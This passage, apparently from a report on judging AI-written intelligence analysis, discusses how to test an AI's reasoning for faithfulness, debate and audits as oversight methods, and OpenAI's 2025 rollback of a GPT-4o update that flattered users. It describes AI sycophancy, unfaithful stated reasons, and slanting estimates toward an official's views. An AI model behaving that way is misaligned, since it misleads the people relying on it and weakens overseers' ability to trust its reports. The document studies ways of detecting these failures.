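An agency can check one aspect of faithfulness without knowing the right answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes changing the fact a model gave as decisive and asking again. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a coup in Karsava at 30 per cent and gives as its main reason that soldiers will receive their back pay in April. The agency starts a new session with a file in which the government has cancelled the payment. If the estimate stays at 30 per cent, the back pay was probably not the real reason. If it rises to 60, the payment did affect the estimate, although the AI may still be wrong about Karsava's soldiers.

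### Whether good reasoning leads to the truth

A mathematical argument proves its conclusion if every step is valid, but careful reasoning in intelligence analysis does not guarantee a correct conclusion. The Dutch trainees' tradecraft, for example, was only weakly linked to their accuracy. No comparable study of AI-written analysis seems to exist.

A persuasive argument can also mislead the person grading it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge chooses an answer after hearing from an adviser who knows more. When the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, judges do worse with one adviser than with two who argue for opposite answers. In versions with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. A good AI would be wrong much less than half the time, so the experiments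 probably overstate the danger of relying on such an AI.

Having two AI systems argue opposite sides therefore seems worth trying on questions nobody can check. Team B's organisers spoiled a similar idea by choosing people who already leaned one way, but an agency can assign sides to AI systems by rule. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four methods of overseeing a stronger AI, in which debate did best but all four worked less well as the AI grew stronger.

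### Training on approval

The AI counterpart of a reader's rating is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The developers then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method is attractive but also dangerous because it works on any question, including those nobody can check.

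Approval is some evidence of truth. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on preferences solved almost as many mathematics problems as the one trained on known answers. The researchers suggest that preferences may partly reflect correctness, which is plausible where people can recognise a good answer. Where they cannot, Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

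In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

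The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who thought it rather thin. OpenAI called its fuller account an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

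The review before launch also relied on users' approval. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong call.

Sincere policymakers also tend to think better of analysts who agree with them, so the users' response is not surprising. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the flattery was obvious and many people were using the model. If an AI slanted its estimate of Iran's intentions toward an official's view, she would have no reason to complain, and perhaps nobody else would see the estimate.

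### What agencies' experience adds

AI differs from human analysts in ways that affect any standard borrowed from intelligence analysis. An agency can ask an AI the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, which makes controlled tests much easier. But copies of one model share its errors, and different models trained on similar data may share errors too. Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, that it can write more than people have time to review, and that its arguments may eventually be too complex for people to follow. Analysts also have careers and reputations to protect, while the closest equivalent for an AI is whatever its developer rewarded in training.

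Of the three standards, accuracy rests on the best-supported assumption, but only for questions similar to those already scored. An agency should therefore score questions as close as possible to the ones it cannot score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot, or finished research that the AI has not seen.

Intelligence agencies are unusual in being able to test an AI against secrets they have collected. An agency that has intercepted the minutes of a foreign cabinet meeting, for example, could give an AI everything except the minutes, ask what the cabinet decided and why, and compare the answer with the minutes. The agency could then score a judgment about intentions, which it can seldom do. The results might overstate the AI's accuracy, because governments that fail to protect their minutes are probably easier to read in other ways. Someone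 other than the AI's developer should also choose the questions, since developers, like analysts, have a reason to prefer easy ones.

Agencies should also audit random samples of the AI's ordinary work, as ODNI does with analysts' papers, as well as its known failures. Experts could take as long as they needed to rebuild each judgment in a finished report from its sources. Reports written for real readers are also less likely than a staged exercise to look like a test to the AI.

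If 5 per cent of reports contain a serious error, 60 random audits have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the auditors recognise only half of such errors, the chance that they find one falls to 78 per cent. If they share the AI's blind spot, they will miss the errors it causes however many reports they audit.

A second AI may catch errors that the auditors miss. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. A stronger checker did help when models had to recall the answer without choices.

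Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but their agreement can mislead if they share errors. Suppose three models are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an agency has no other evidence. If their errors are independent, they are right 98 per cent of the time when all three agree. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 80 per cent of the time. Shared sources similarly made the intelligence services' agreement about Iraq's weapons weaker evidence.

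Mixing standards can help for the same reason, provided that they do not fail together. Chang's volunteers did fairly well when the researchers judged them on both accuracy and process, but with an AI it also matters which measure the developer uses in training. If a developer trains an AI to get high marks for its reasoning, those marks become weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful. It would be safer to train on scored forecasts and use the reasoning grades, along with checks like the one on Karsava's back pay, only as tests. Developers would give up a training method that works well in mathematics, but that seems worthwhile for judgments nobody can check, where an agency has few other ways to find out that something is wrong.

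Finally, the people an AI serves should not be the ones who grade it. OpenAI let users' approval influence both the training of a GPT-4o update and the decision to release it. The developer should not grade the AI either, because it has a product to sell. It is in a similar position to the CIA managers whose views analysts felt pressed to match.

An independent grader could test for flattery even without knowing the right answer. It could give an AI the same file twice, once with a note that the official who will read its analysis believes a foreign government is arming rebels, and once with a note that she doubts it. If the AI put the chance at 70 per cent in the first case and 45 in the second, it would be shifting its estimate toward her view. An official's opinion can be evidence if she knows something that is not in the file, so both notes should say that she has seen only the file.
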